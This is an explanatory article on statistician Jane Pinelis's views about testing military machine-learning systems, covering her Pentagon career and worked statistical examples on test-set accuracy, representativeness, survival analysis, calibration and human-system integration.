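# Jane Pinelis on the statistical and data challenges of testing machine learning systems

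## Jane Pinelis and the military testing system she set out to change

Yevgeniya (Jane) Pinelis is a statistician who has spent most of her career testing military equipment and from 2020 led artificial intelligence testing at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). Her field is test and evaluation, the Pentagon's process for measuring whether a system works and informing decisions to buy, field or change it. The armed services built that process around aircraft, missiles and similar equipment, which engineers specify in advance, test before fielding and then leave largely unchanged. Machine learning software learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Pinelis argues that machine learning strains the process, largely for statistical reasons. Testers can sample only a small part of the conditions a system will meet, and the results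 carry over poorly to the rest.

### Career and public record

Pinelis earned all her degrees at the University of Michigan, including a doctorate in statistics, according to her biography at CSIS, a Washington think tank. She then worked for the Institute for Defense Analyses and for CNA Corporation, which runs the Center for Naval Analyses. At the Marine Corps' operational testing unit, she led the design and analysis of a much-publicised study of integrating women into combat roles. She also managed the test science team that supports the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees operational testing for the whole Pentagon. So she came to machine learning as an operational tester, and her proposals seem intended to extend the existing system rather than replace it.

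In her first AI post, she was the first director of test and evaluation at Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to apply machine learning to drone imagery. In January 2020, after nearly four years at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, she became the JAIC's first chief of test and evaluation, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. She announced her departure in December 2021 but returned almost immediately in a new part-time post, chief of AI assurance. DefenseScoop's *JAIC creates new position for ‘AI assurance’* describes the post as covering both testing and AI ethics policy. She kept it when the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) absorbed the JAIC in 2022.

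She has since worked full-time at the Applied Physics Laboratory as chief AI engineer of one of its branches. The CDA Institute's *Jane Pinelis*, a speaker biography from December 2024, still gives her that title. The Org's *Yevgeniya Pinelis*, an undated directory entry, is headed "Chief Scientist, Special Operations", but its text calls her chief AI engineer. The heading is weak evidence of a newer job.

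The public record of Pinelis's argument is thin. *Progress in Test and Evaluation of AI-enabled Systems in the DoD* (Pinelis, 2021) is its fullest statement, a slide deck she presented on 29 October 2021 to the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a federally funded centre at Stevens Institute of Technology. The slides are mostly short lists, and SERC posted them without a transcript. The other sources are press interviews, panel summaries, a ChinaTalk podcast episode, and *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Director Holds News Conference* (DVIDS, 2021), a 65-minute video of a Pentagon news conference at which she appeared with two colleagues. Most of the dated material is from 2020 to 2024. Because the slides leave out most of the reasoning behind their conclusions, anyone who sets out her case has to reconstruct some of the steps and keep her own words separate from what her office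 published.

### How the Pentagon traditionally tests equipment

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study for the Department of the Air Force, describes the testing sequence the department has followed. It begins with written requirements. The programme's management office then draws up a master plan that sets the performance thresholds, the criteria for judging them and the points at which officials will decide whether to continue.

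In developmental testing, which comes next, engineers check components, then subsystems, then the integrated system against technical specifications and the terms of the contract. For an aircraft, much of this work is checking whether it is safe to fly. In operational testing, testers then assess whether representative users can accomplish the mission with a realistic version of the system, under conditions as close to combat as testers can manage.

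The Air Force has kept these two phases strictly separate for aircraft. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to its designers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. A system that passes both can go to the field. It reaches "initial operating capability" when an ordinary unit can use it effectively. Testing and development end when it reaches "full operational capability", often years later, by showing that it can perform all its intended missions.

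To help keep military testing independent, federal law establishes the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation and requires the president to fill it "without regard to political affiliation", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Amy Henninger*, a nominee for the job.

The sequence depends on some assumptions that nobody needed to state when testing aircraft. The design has to stay fixed, because the results of an operational test apply to the version tested, and a programme that then stops testing relies on later versions behaving much the same. The testers have to know the relevant conditions beforehand, because the plan sets the criteria before anyone has used the system in earnest. Engineers also have to be able to trace the causes of failures. Sending a failed aircraft back to its designers makes sense because somebody can find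 a cracked bracket, replace it, and be fairly sure that the rest of the aircraft works as it did before.

Real programmes have never fully met these assumptions, and ordinary software made them harder to meet even before machine learning. In *Weapon Systems Testing*, a 2026 presentation for the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, Durbin tells the Pentagon to update its testing policies for weapons in general and calls iterative testing crucial to modern product development. Part of Pinelis's complaint therefore applies to any system that changes often, and the part specific to machine learning must come from how such models get their behaviour.

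Project Maven, Pinelis's own first case, hardly went through the sequence. The National Academies' committee cites Maven as one of the few examples it knew of AI in major Air Force programmes, and notes that the Air Force added such capabilities after fielding, outside the traditional acquisition process. One speaker told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this [type of] T&E."

### How a model learns, and how developers score it

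To build a model that recognises vehicles in aerial photographs, developers collect images, and people label each one as, for example, a truck, a car, a tank or no vehicle. The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given an image, it produces a score for each possible label. A second function, the loss, measures how far those scores are from the correct answer. A training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. With n images xᵢ and their labels yᵢ, training searches for parameters θ that make the average loss, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ), as small as possible.

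A model can get a low loss by memorising its training images, which would make it useless on new ones. Developers therefore keep some labelled data, called the test set, out of training and use it only for scoring. For example, if a team trains a model on 8,000 of its 10,000 labelled images and the model correctly labels 1,840 of the other 2,000, its accuracy on the test set is 1,840/2,000, or 92%. That figure is an estimate, and statisticians attach a confidence interval to show how much it could vary with the random choice of images.

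In a May 2020 profile of Pinelis's team at the JAIC, the center reported that it had bought a "test harness", software that runs vendors' models on representative test data, scores them on accuracy and other measures, and supports recommendations on which to field. It was first used in logistics.

No one writes down what a truck looks like in this procedure. A requirement can specify that the model must find 90% of trucks, but the model learns how to find them from the images. If most of the trucks in the training set stood on paved roads, the model may have learned to rely on the road, and a test set from the same collection would not reveal this. When the model later misses a truck in snow, the analogy with the cracked bracket fails, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. The developers add snowy images and train again, which shifts parameters throughout the model and can change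 its answers on images it used to get right.

The National Academies' committee calls it "a certainty" that fielded models will encounter conditions missing from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways.

### The three claims of 2021

In the abstract that SERC (2021) published for her talk, Pinelis accepts that the objectives of independent government testing are "similar between traditional and AI-enabled systems". A commander still wants to know whether a system works with the soldiers who will use it, in the place where they will use it. Pinelis argues that the science, practice, skills and infrastructure of testing need an update. She does not ask for a lower bar for AI or an exemption from independent testing.

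One three-sentence slide in the deck contains the core of the argument. According to its first sentence, the tasks that AI performs are "dynamic and poorly constrained", success is hard to define or measure, and failures are catastrophic. The claim that success is hard to define is plausible. A missile test can check whether the missile lands within a given distance of its target, but a model that flags vehicles for an intelligence analyst might find more of them than its predecessor and still do harm by overwhelming the analyst with false alarms. The right measure then depends on the analyst's workload and the consequences of missing a vehicle, and a written requirement may omit both.

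"Catastrophic" is harder to accept as a general statement. It fits a targeting system, but the Pentagon also uses AI for many routine tasks. Pinelis is more measured elsewhere in her deck, where she describes a testing process whose steps scale to the mission's requirements and asks for systems whose failures are "graceful". Both make sense only if failures vary in severity. The defensible version of the claim is that some failures would be catastrophic and that testers cannot always tell beforehand which ones.

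Pinelis's most statistical claim is that testers can cover only a fraction of the conditions in which an AI system will operate, and that generalising from their results is "difficult to impossible". As an invented example, suppose that ten factors, such as weather, season, altitude and terrain, affect a vehicle detector, and that each can take four values. There are then 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. A team that tested a hundred a day would need nearly 29 years to test each one once.

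Conventional equipment has the same problem, and military statisticians have long handled it with design of experiments, the planning of which conditions to test and how often. They test a well-chosen few and estimate performance in the rest. The estimates hold up when performance varies smoothly. If a radar detects an aircraft reliably at 40 kilometres and poorly at 60, its performance at 50 will almost certainly lie somewhere between. Such estimates are harder to justify for a learned model, because nobody knows in advance which features of an image it relies on, and a change that looks trivial to a person may greatly affect its output. The slide gives no reason for the claim, but this is the most likely one. If it is right, the difficulty comes less from the number of possible conditions than from how poorly the tested ones predict the rest.

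Taken literally, though, "impossible" is too strong, because if no result generalised, the JAIC's harness could not have supported a recommendation to field anything. Pinelis evidently thinks that testers can widen what they cover. On a panel reported by AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, she called for "live, virtual and constructive" simulations, which mix real people using real equipment, real people in simulators, and wholly simulated forces. She also wanted ways to store test data.

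The last point on the slide is that the Pentagon must integrate an adaptive testing process across the "cradle-to-grave" life of a system. This follows from the earlier points, because if a test before fielding covers only part of what a system will encounter, much of the missing evidence will emerge only when the system is used in the field. Somebody has to collect that evidence and test again whenever the developers update the model.

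According to the heading above the three sentences, the Pentagon also has "to come up with our own solutions". The National Academies' study supports her on this point. Commercial tools for monitoring and retraining models are often designed for a constant, fast data connection, which forward units in a conflict would probably lack.

She was too hopeful about timing. On another slide, she put the Pentagon two years away from scaling AI testing across the enterprise, which meant late 2023. That year the National Academies' committee found that the Air Force had not yet developed a standard and repeatable process for integrating, testing and sustaining AI. The idea of testing throughout a system's life has fared better, though so far only as a plan. In its *2025 Annual Report*, DOT&E plans to overhaul testing policy for acquisition programmes generally and to draw on data from a programme's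 whole life, including contractors' tests and the operational use of early versions.

### Justified confidence

Pinelis prefers to aim for justified confidence in AI, meaning confidence that evidence supports and that testers can measure and calibrate. Officials often say instead that soldiers must be able to trust AI, and she sometimes uses the word "trust" too. Trust is a state of mind, and a good demonstration or a likeable interface can raise it without improving the system. Her 2021 slides list both over-trust, which leads to misuse, and under-trust, which leads people to leave a useful system switched off. In another invented example, a detector is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in haze. More trust would help an operator who ignores the detector in clear weather after a bad day in haze, but not one who relies on it equally in both conditions and so has too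 much confidence in it in haze.

Pinelis also said, in a January 2022 statement carried by DefenseScoop, that soldiers need "a different set of evidence" to be confident in a system than a procurement official or an allied country would. She did not spell out the three sets. Soldiers presumably need to know when the system fails and what failure looks like to the operator, while the official presumably needs to know whether it meets the contract and beats the alternatives. An ally may need assurance that the system will work alongside its own forces and within its own legal limits, perhaps without seeing the underlying data.

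A single accuracy figure doesn't give any of these people all the information they need, which is why Pinelis is interested in AI assurance. GovCIO Media's *DOD CDAO Defines AI Goals For Warfighter Support* (2022) reports that she described assurance as the arguments and evidence that a system can meet its users' requirements and perform adequately in an operational environment. Test results are part of this, but her January 2022 statement also allows formal mathematical reasoning and "qualitative logical arguments".

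An argument tailored to its audience can become salesmanship, especially when the office making it also wants the system fielded. To guard against this, every audience's argument would have to draw on the same results, including the bad ones, and the people who produce those results would have to be independent of the people who build the system, as the traditional process already requires for operational testing. Some of what an assurance argument must cover is also hard to measure. In August 2020 remarks reported by ExecutiveGov, Pinelis said that ethics requirements are "very qualitative" and that testers have to translate them into something objective and quantifiable.

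## What a score on a test set can and cannot show

In June 2021, four months before her SERC talk, Pinelis spoke at a workshop run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary*, she said that AI brings new failure modes and depends on its training data, so the quality and representativeness of those data are critical. She also listed two statistical methods, design of experiments and "survival analysis", among the principles of the JAIC's testing framework. The first step in the framework is to run the algorithm on reserved test data, and the resulting score is easy to misread.

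### The score as an estimate

Suppose that a vehicle detector labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. (All the figures for this detector are invented.) The Wilson interval, a standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion, runs from about 88% to 92% around that score of 90%. With p for the observed proportion, n for the number of images and z = 1.96, its ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

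The formula assumes that the team drew its images independently and from the same mix of conditions the detector will encounter in use. The team can't check either assumption from the calculation itself.

The mix is the question of operational representativeness. Suppose the team now sorts its images by time of day:

| Images | Correct | Total | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 886 | 980 | 90.4% | 88% to 92% |
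| Night | 14 | 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| All | 900 | 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% |

A unit that flies half its missions at night should expect an accuracy of about 0.5 × 90.4% + 0.5 × 70%, or 80%, which is well outside the interval for the whole test set. Even the 80% is uncertain, because it depends on a night accuracy estimated from 20 images. If the true night accuracy is between 48% and 85%, the unit's overall accuracy is between about 69% and 88%.

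The team could have avoided most of this without labelling any more images. With 500 day and 500 night images and the same two accuracies, the margin of error on the mission figure would be about 2.4 percentage points instead of roughly 10. A good test set therefore often contains a much larger share of a rare but important condition than the archive does, and the testers then weight the results to match the mission.

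They can do so only if somebody recorded the time of day. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), from the Pentagon's developmental testing office rather than Pinelis, tells testers to check that the data cover the whole intended mission and are statistically representative of it. It recommends "data cards" that record where the data came from, when and why someone collected them, and what the developers did to them afterwards. It also warns that bias is especially hard to find when it affects groups the data do not identify.

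A failure of independence is harder to notice. Suppose the 1,000 images are frames from 20 videos, 50 from each. Neighbouring frames show the same trucks from nearly the same angle, so the detector tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong. Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if frames from one video are no more alike than frames from different videos and 1 if they are interchangeable. With m frames per video, the clustering multiplies the variance of the estimate by the "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, and the 1,000 frames provide only as much information as about 39 independent ones. The interval around 90% then widens to about 77% to 96%.

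Labelling more frames from the same videos adds little information. Ten thousand frames from the same 20 videos would be worth about 40 independent frames, whereas 1,000 frames from 200 videos would be worth about 333, so the money should be spent on new flights. If all 20 night images came from one flight, they would be worth about two independent images. For a similar reason, developers should keep all frames from a video in either the training data or the test set. Otherwise, a model can score well by recognising scenes it has already seen.

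Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about a system's failure rate. A system that fails 1% of the time will still get through 300 independent trials without a failure about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Zero failures in 300 trials therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. The usual approximation for this upper limit is 3/n, where n is the number of independent trials, so showing that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

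### Choosing which conditions to test

Well before machine learning arrived, the Pentagon turned to design of experiments to address the cost of testing. The Institute for Defense Analyses' *Test and Evaluation* presents the method as an answer to the question "How much testing is enough?" and credits DOT&E with championing it. Ten factors with three values each, one fewer than in the earlier example, still make 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations.

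A factorial design varies many factors at once, so each test gives information about all of them. For these ten factors, a standard fractional design needs only 27 combinations, and each value of each factor appears in nine of them. To estimate the effect of darkness, the analyst compares the nine night combinations with the nine daytime ones, and the other factors balance out. This method assumes that the effects add up. Suppose the detector relies on colour in haze and on sharp outlines in the dark, and that each condition alone lowers its score by 10 points. The analysis would predict a loss of 20 points on a hazy night, but the real loss could be much larger because the detector loses both colour and outlines. Bigger designs can estimate chosen interactions of this kind if the testers think of them beforehand.

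Combinatorial testing comes from software engineering, and it usually aims to cover every pair of factor values at least once. Ten factors with three values each produce 405 such pairs, and about 15 well-chosen tests cover them all. This is very efficient for finding bugs that appear every time two particular settings are combined, but it works poorly for a model that gets 70% of night images right, because a single night result gives very little information about that rate.

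In a sequential design, testers use the results so far to choose the next test or decide when to stop. In October 2021, Pinelis listed sequential test design as an area of current research, with DOT&E and the Institute for Defense Analyses among those working on it. This approach can save many trials. For example, a plan that allows no failures in 300 trials can end at the first failure. But the team has to fix the stopping rule in advance, because testers who check the results after every batch and stop when they look good will pass too many bad systems.

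Pinelis's doubts about generalising most likely arise because a learned model's performance need not change smoothly between the tested points, a concern that the Department of Defense's guidebook supports. An aircraft's behaviour can also change abruptly, notably near the speed of sound, but engineers know from physics where to look. For most machine learning, no theory predicts where such changes occur. The guidebook concludes that standard test designs tend to make these systems look more predictable than they are and to miss their worst behaviour.

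Her recommendation still stands, because the guidebook accepts that design of experiments might describe a system's average performance. It proposes a separate search for the worst cases, in which testers use each result to look for failures "lurking between the design points". The automated tools for this search need an approved simulation to run in. Because the testers deliberately look for failures, the share of their tests that fail does not estimate how often the system will fail in use. A team needs both kinds of testing and cannot combine the results into one number.

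### Survival analysis

Survival analysis is the statistics of how long something lasts before an event such as a patient's death or a pump's breakdown. Its main advantage is that it makes proper use of cases in which the event has not happened yet. In a hypothetical 40-hour trial, ten drones carry the detector. One detector fails at 10 hours. At 15 hours a commander withdraws two drones with working detectors for another job. A second detector fails at 20 hours, and the other six are still working when the trial ends. Ignoring the withdrawn drones gives a survival rate of 6 in 8, or 75%, and counting them as survivors gives 80%. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, counts each drone until its detector fails or it leaves the trial. Nine of the ten detectors were still working after the first failure, and six of the seven left in the trial were still working after the second, so the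 estimate is 9/10 × 6/7, or 77%.

NIST recorded only the name of the method, so we don't know how Pinelis applied it. The most likely link is reliability, because a survival curve estimates the probability that a system performs correctly "during a specific time duration", which is how Pinelis defined reliability in her October slides.

It is hard to decide what counts as the event for a detector. Detectors make small mistakes all the time, so testers might choose the first missed tank or the first day on which accuracy drops below some threshold, and these choices would produce very different curves. The Department of Defense also cautions that software does not wear out and that the discovery of its defects does not follow traditional statistical models of failure. Survival analysis can be used without wear, but its forecasts assume that conditions next month will resemble those last month.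 A detector that fails in snow may run for a thousand hours in summer, and a curve fitted to those hours would not predict its failures in winter.

### Confidence in a single prediction

The word "confidence" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. A confidence interval expresses the testers' uncertainty about the model's average accuracy, and it shrinks as they collect more independent data. A model's confidence is the score it gives one answer, such as 0.9 for "truck", and more testing doesn't change it.

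That score is useful to an operator if it is calibrated, which means that among all the predictions given a score of s, a fraction s are correct:

P(correct | score = s) = s.

To check this, testers group predictions by score and compare each group's average score with its accuracy. If the detector gives 200 predictions a score of about 0.95 and only 170 of them are right, it is overconfident in that range by 10 points.

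But calibration has the same weakness as accuracy. Suppose the detector gives every image a score of 0.90. It is perfectly calibrated on the test set above, since 900 of the 1,000 answers are right, but identical scores don't help the operator pick out doubtful images. Only 70% of the answers are right at night, so on a mission flown half at night, the scores would still be 0.90 but only about 80% of the answers would be right. Calibration holds for a particular mix of conditions, so testers have to measure calibration on night images to have justified confidence in the detector at night.

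Pinelis described another check in a June 2022 talk, summarised in the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023). Her office's "confidence assessment" calculates how far a new data point lies from everything the model has trained on. The calculation doesn't require the correct answer for a new image, so it could flag night images as unfamiliar before anyone labels them. She noted that it also helps decide which data to label first. The distance doesn't give the probability that the model is right, because a model can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. Testers still have to measure how accuracy falls as distance grows.

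She also mentioned a new method of calibrating "model competency", meant to help assess whether a model will do as well in a different operational environment as it did in testing. When a committee member asked how her group would handle a change of environment, she said it would train the system as well as it could on the data it had, but that much of the emphasis should be on learning after the system is fielded. Her answer suggests that a test set can show little beforehand about how a system will do in a new environment.

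### Turning requirements into numbers

All of this assumes that testers know what to measure. Nextgov's *JAIC to expand ethics team* (2020) gives a fuller version of Pinelis's August 2020 remark that ethics requirements are "very qualitative", quoting her as saying that testers must make them quantifiable "for each product". She also suggested that the Pentagon would not move beyond using AI to speed up tedious processes until it knew how to quantify and test its ethical principles.

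An example in Wiesbrock's *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) shows why Pinelis is right and how hard testing is. A system watches for people on railway tracks and may miss at most one in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and two dark-skinned people in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million and the system passes, although it misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. Wiesbrock proposes applying the limit to each group separately, which is an improvement that a tester can check. But a system that missed one group at the permitted rate and the other a hundred times less often would still pass, which is hard to reconcile with Wiesbrock's starting principle that quality must not depend on skin colour. Somebody has to decide whether fairness means a common limit or equal rates, because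 statistics cannot settle it.

Critics of quantification can also point to ordinary performance requirements. The Department of Defense gives the hypothetical example of a detector that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contract rewards a high probability of detecting an attack, training will penalize missed attacks heavily and false alarms will multiply, possibly until the detector is unusable. In an invented example, a detector that samples once a minute and raises a false alarm on 1% of samples would make a unit reach for its masks about 14 times a day.

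Pinelis's office used several standard measures, including precision (the share of alarms that are real), recall (the share of real cases that the system finds) and the F1 score, which combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 treats precision and recall as equally important. Few soldiers would accept that weighting in a nerve gas detector, and the guidebook warns that a generic balanced measure will almost never be the ideal target for a military model.

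The objection is sound, but it is more an argument against choosing measures carelessly than against measuring. If a commander can say how many false alarms a day the unit will tolerate, testers can find the detection rate the system achieves at that limit. If nobody can say, a precise score will hide the disagreement, and it would be more honest to write a judgement instead.

### Whether results generalise

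Pinelis claimed that generalising from test results is "difficult to impossible". Ten months later, Elliott (2022), then the CDAO's chief of test and evaluation, presented an almost identical slide in *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* that described it only as "difficult". The CDAO's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022), an information sheet from the month before Elliott's presentation, instead described testing all operating conditions as impossible, which is a better use of the word.

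Wiesbrock generalizes the reweighting in the day and night example to an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system has to work. The modeller lists the things and conditions that can occur, divides each into classes (such as strong, moderate or weak wind), and states how often each class occurs and how the classes depend on one another. Software uses this information to complete a Bayesian network, which gives a probability for every combination of classes. Testers then draw combinations at random from the network, fill in exact values and render each one as a scene in a simulator.

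A system's score depends heavily on the mix of cases in the test set. In Wiesbrock's toy example, a system recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy, while another reverses the proportions and reports 86%. With the actual ratio of dogs to cats in Germany, about three to four, the accuracy is 90.7%. Wiesbrock objects to combinatorial testing for the same reason, because it picks combinations without regard to how often they occur.

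Once the probabilities are in place, the question of when to stop has an answer. Let p₀ be the highest acceptable failure rate, p the rate that the developers expect, and α and β the tolerated risks of rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one. The number of tests needed is then

n ≥ [z₁₋α√(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β√(p₀(1 − p₀))]² / (p − p₀)²,

where the z values come from the normal distribution. If a detector may fail 10% of the time, its developers expect 5%, and both risks are 5%, the formula calls for about 290 tests. If it may fail 1% of the time and they expect 0.5%, it calls for about 3,100. Testers can also reweight old results to fit a new mix, provided that they have some data from every class that matters, though the precision changes when they do.

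With this method, however, the difficulty lies in modelling the conditions. Ideally the modeller would keep dividing the classes until the failure rate was even within each one, but Wiesbrock concedes that this is hardly feasible to do systematically. The demonstration also uses a simplified railway. Its probabilities come from published statistics where these exist, and in several places where they don't, the probabilities are assumed to be uniform.

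A railway has long weather records and no enemy trying to fool the detector. In war, only some of the probabilities are as easy to find. Climate records and maps can supply the weather, daylight and terrain, and planners can supply the altitude and hours of their own flights. The enemy decides the rest, including the camouflage, the decoys and when the vehicles move. Elliott lists adversaries who adapt to a system's weaknesses among the reasons for monitoring it after fielding. An enemy who learns that the detector is poor at night will move at night, so the probability of a night image depends partly on how poorly the detector performs at night and can't be found in past records.

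Testers can still report accuracy for a range of mixes of conditions. If q is the share of images taken at night, the invented detector's expected accuracy is 90.4 − 20.4q percent, which falls from about 90% when no images are taken at night to 70% when all are. If the enemy can choose the hour, the team should plan on 70%, and it would need about 320 independent night images to estimate that figure to within five points. This method works only for conditions that somebody thought to list. If the enemy fields a new kind of decoy, the test set has no images of it to reweight, and Pinelis's "impossible" is close to the truth in that case.

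## Testing the whole system with its users in realistic conditions

Pinelis's framework for testing AI goes beyond the test set because a field exercise can include a kind of decoy that the test set lacks, if the people playing the enemy are free to invent one. She told the 2021 workshop, as NIST recorded, that testing at the Pentagon has four "pillars": running the algorithm on reserved test data, system integration, human-system integration and operational tests. Each level is more realistic than the one before and usually more expensive.

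### The four levels

A detector might mark vehicles in drone video for an intelligence analyst. Running it on reserved data measures how often it labels stored images correctly, but doesn't test the equipment around it.

In system integration testing, the team connects the detector to the drone, the data link and the analyst's display. Pinelis lists five properties to check: functionality, reliability, interoperability, compatibility and security. Interoperability means that systems from different manufacturers can readily connect and communicate. Integration testing can expose faults that would not show up in tests on stored images. The detector might lose accuracy because the link compresses the video, or it might find every truck but send coordinates in a format that the display misreads, putting each mark 200 metres from its truck.

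Human-system integration testing adds the analyst. Even marks that appear in the right place may not help, perhaps because they cover details the analyst needs to see.

In an operational test, an ordinary unit uses the system on a mission over several nights, alongside its other duties, while an opposing force hides trucks under nets and jams the link. Testers check whether the unit finds a convoy in time to act. A system that passed every earlier level of testing can still fail if, for example, approval for a strike takes an hour and the convoy leaves after 40 minutes.

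The cheaper levels of testing are still worthwhile, because testers who see a unit miss a convoy may not know why. If the detector found similar trucks in stored images and the display showed them in the right place during earlier tests, the testers can concentrate on the analyst, the unit's procedures and the conditions that night.

### Why a more accurate model can make a worse team

Pinelis organizes the human factors around what operators do with a system: observe and orient themselves, decide, and act. She lists more than 40, and accuracy is only one of them. Others include "boundary awareness", which presumably means knowing where the system stops working, and "off-label" use, which means using the system for jobs it wasn't designed to do.

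Some simple arithmetic shows how much these factors can matter. Let r be the share of vehicles that the detector marks, a the share of those correct marks that the analyst accepts, and m the share of unmarked vehicles that the analyst finds unaided. Together they find

ra + (1 − r)m

of the vehicles. With invented figures:

| Situation | r | a | m | Found by the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector, attentive analyst | 80% | 95% | 60% | 88% |
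| New detector, over-trust | 90% | 95% | 10% | 86.5% |
| New detector, disuse | 90% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The new detector marks more vehicles, but an analyst who over-trusts it hardly searches the rest of the image, and the team finds slightly fewer vehicles than before. Disuse is worse in this example, because an analyst who has seen too many false alarms rejects 40% of the correct marks. The value of m also depends on whether people and the detector tend to miss the same vehicles. If camouflage hides vehicles from both, even an attentive analyst will add little.

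Workload can also undo an improvement. Suppose the analyst can check 120 marks an hour. At one setting, the detector finds 80% of vehicles and produces 100 marks an hour, so the analyst checks them all. At a more sensitive setting, it finds 90% but produces 200 marks an hour, so 80 go unchecked. If the analyst chooses which marks to check at random, the checked marks cover only 54% of the vehicles.

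Pinelis lists low workload as a concern too, along with inattention and complacency. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) review research on automation in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They report that more automation improves routine performance and often reduces workload, but also makes operators less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation fails. A trial made up only of routine runs would therefore make the system look better than it is, so testers have to include some failures.

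They also need a way to measure how much operators rely on the system. The share of recommendations that operators approve is a poor measure of this, because it rises both when the system improves and when approving becomes a habit. Richard and colleagues recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them. Testers could also plant a few marks they know to be wrong and count how many the analyst accepts. At a webinar hosted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Pinelis said that people who automate tools to help humans must also "consider how the humans might behave".

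### Tactical tests and graceful failure

A conventional programme works towards a large formal trial, the initial operational test and evaluation. In her 2021 framework for operational testing, Pinelis proposes building up to it with smaller, more frequent "tactical" tests. These would take place in several environments and against various threats, each stressing one aspect of the mission. In one test of the detector, analysts might watch live video for an afternoon while an opposing force tries out camouflage. Another test might jam the data link for an hour.

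The framework also treats decisions as a kind of performance. Pinelis divides them into perceptual ("What?"), procedural ("How?") and executive decisions, which set goals, and notes that the kind of decision influences how to test. She doesn't elaborate, but each kind has to be judged differently. The question of whether a shape is a truck has a right answer, which testers know because they placed the truck there. There are several good ways to search a valley, so testers have to compare results such as the time taken and the area covered. Whether to abandon the search and protect a convoy depends on what the commander wants, and experienced officers may disagree. A detector makes only perceptual decisions, but an autonomous drone may make all three kinds, and its skill at recognising trucks is poor evidence that it will choose its goals well.

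Finally, Pinelis accepts that nobody can test for everything. Some failures will be of kinds that testers knew about but could not measure, and others of kinds that nobody imagined. She wants all of them to be "graceful", which in practice means that people have the time and the means to limit the damage. For example, a drone that loses its link could fly home, and testers can check this by deliberately cutting the link.

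It is harder to make a system fail gracefully when nobody foresaw the failure. A detector could warn the analyst that an image is too dark, but it will give no warning if it labels a tank as a rock with a score of 0.98. Protection against unforeseen failures has to work whatever the cause. Examples include a limit on where a drone can fly and a person with an off switch. Testers need such protection too. At the CSET webinar, Ashley Llorens of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory pointed out that autonomous systems can be hard to test safely "even on a test range".

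An off switch can also cut a test short. Josh Wallin, who wrote a 2025 report on military AI testing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described tests of an autonomous dogfighting program built for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, the program easily beat a human pilot in simulation. The agency then put it in a real aircraft with an experienced test pilot, who could disable it and take control. The test pilots switched it off at once when it tried many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited its developers in simulation.

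It is unclear from Wallin's account whether the manoeuvres were dangerous or only unfamiliar, and the shutdowns make that hard to find out. In survival analysis, a flight that the pilot stops early resembles a drone that a commander withdraws from a trial. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is sound only if withdrawals are unrelated to approaching failure, but these pilots stopped flights because of what the program was doing. Testers who treat the stopped flights as ordinary withdrawals may overestimate the program's safety, while counting every one as a failure may lead them to reject manoeuvres that would have worked. Wallin recommends involving operators early in development and testing. Pilots who had watched the simulations could have told the developers which manoeuvres they would not tolerate, or learned why some of them were safe.

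### Few trials and little statistical power

Realistic trials are expensive and sometimes dangerous, so testers run few of them, perhaps too few to detect even a large improvement. Suppose a unit finds its target in 60% of missions without the detector and 80% with it (invented figures again). A trial with 20 missions of each kind has only about a 28% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. Raising this chance, called the test's power, to 80% would take about 80 missions of each kind.

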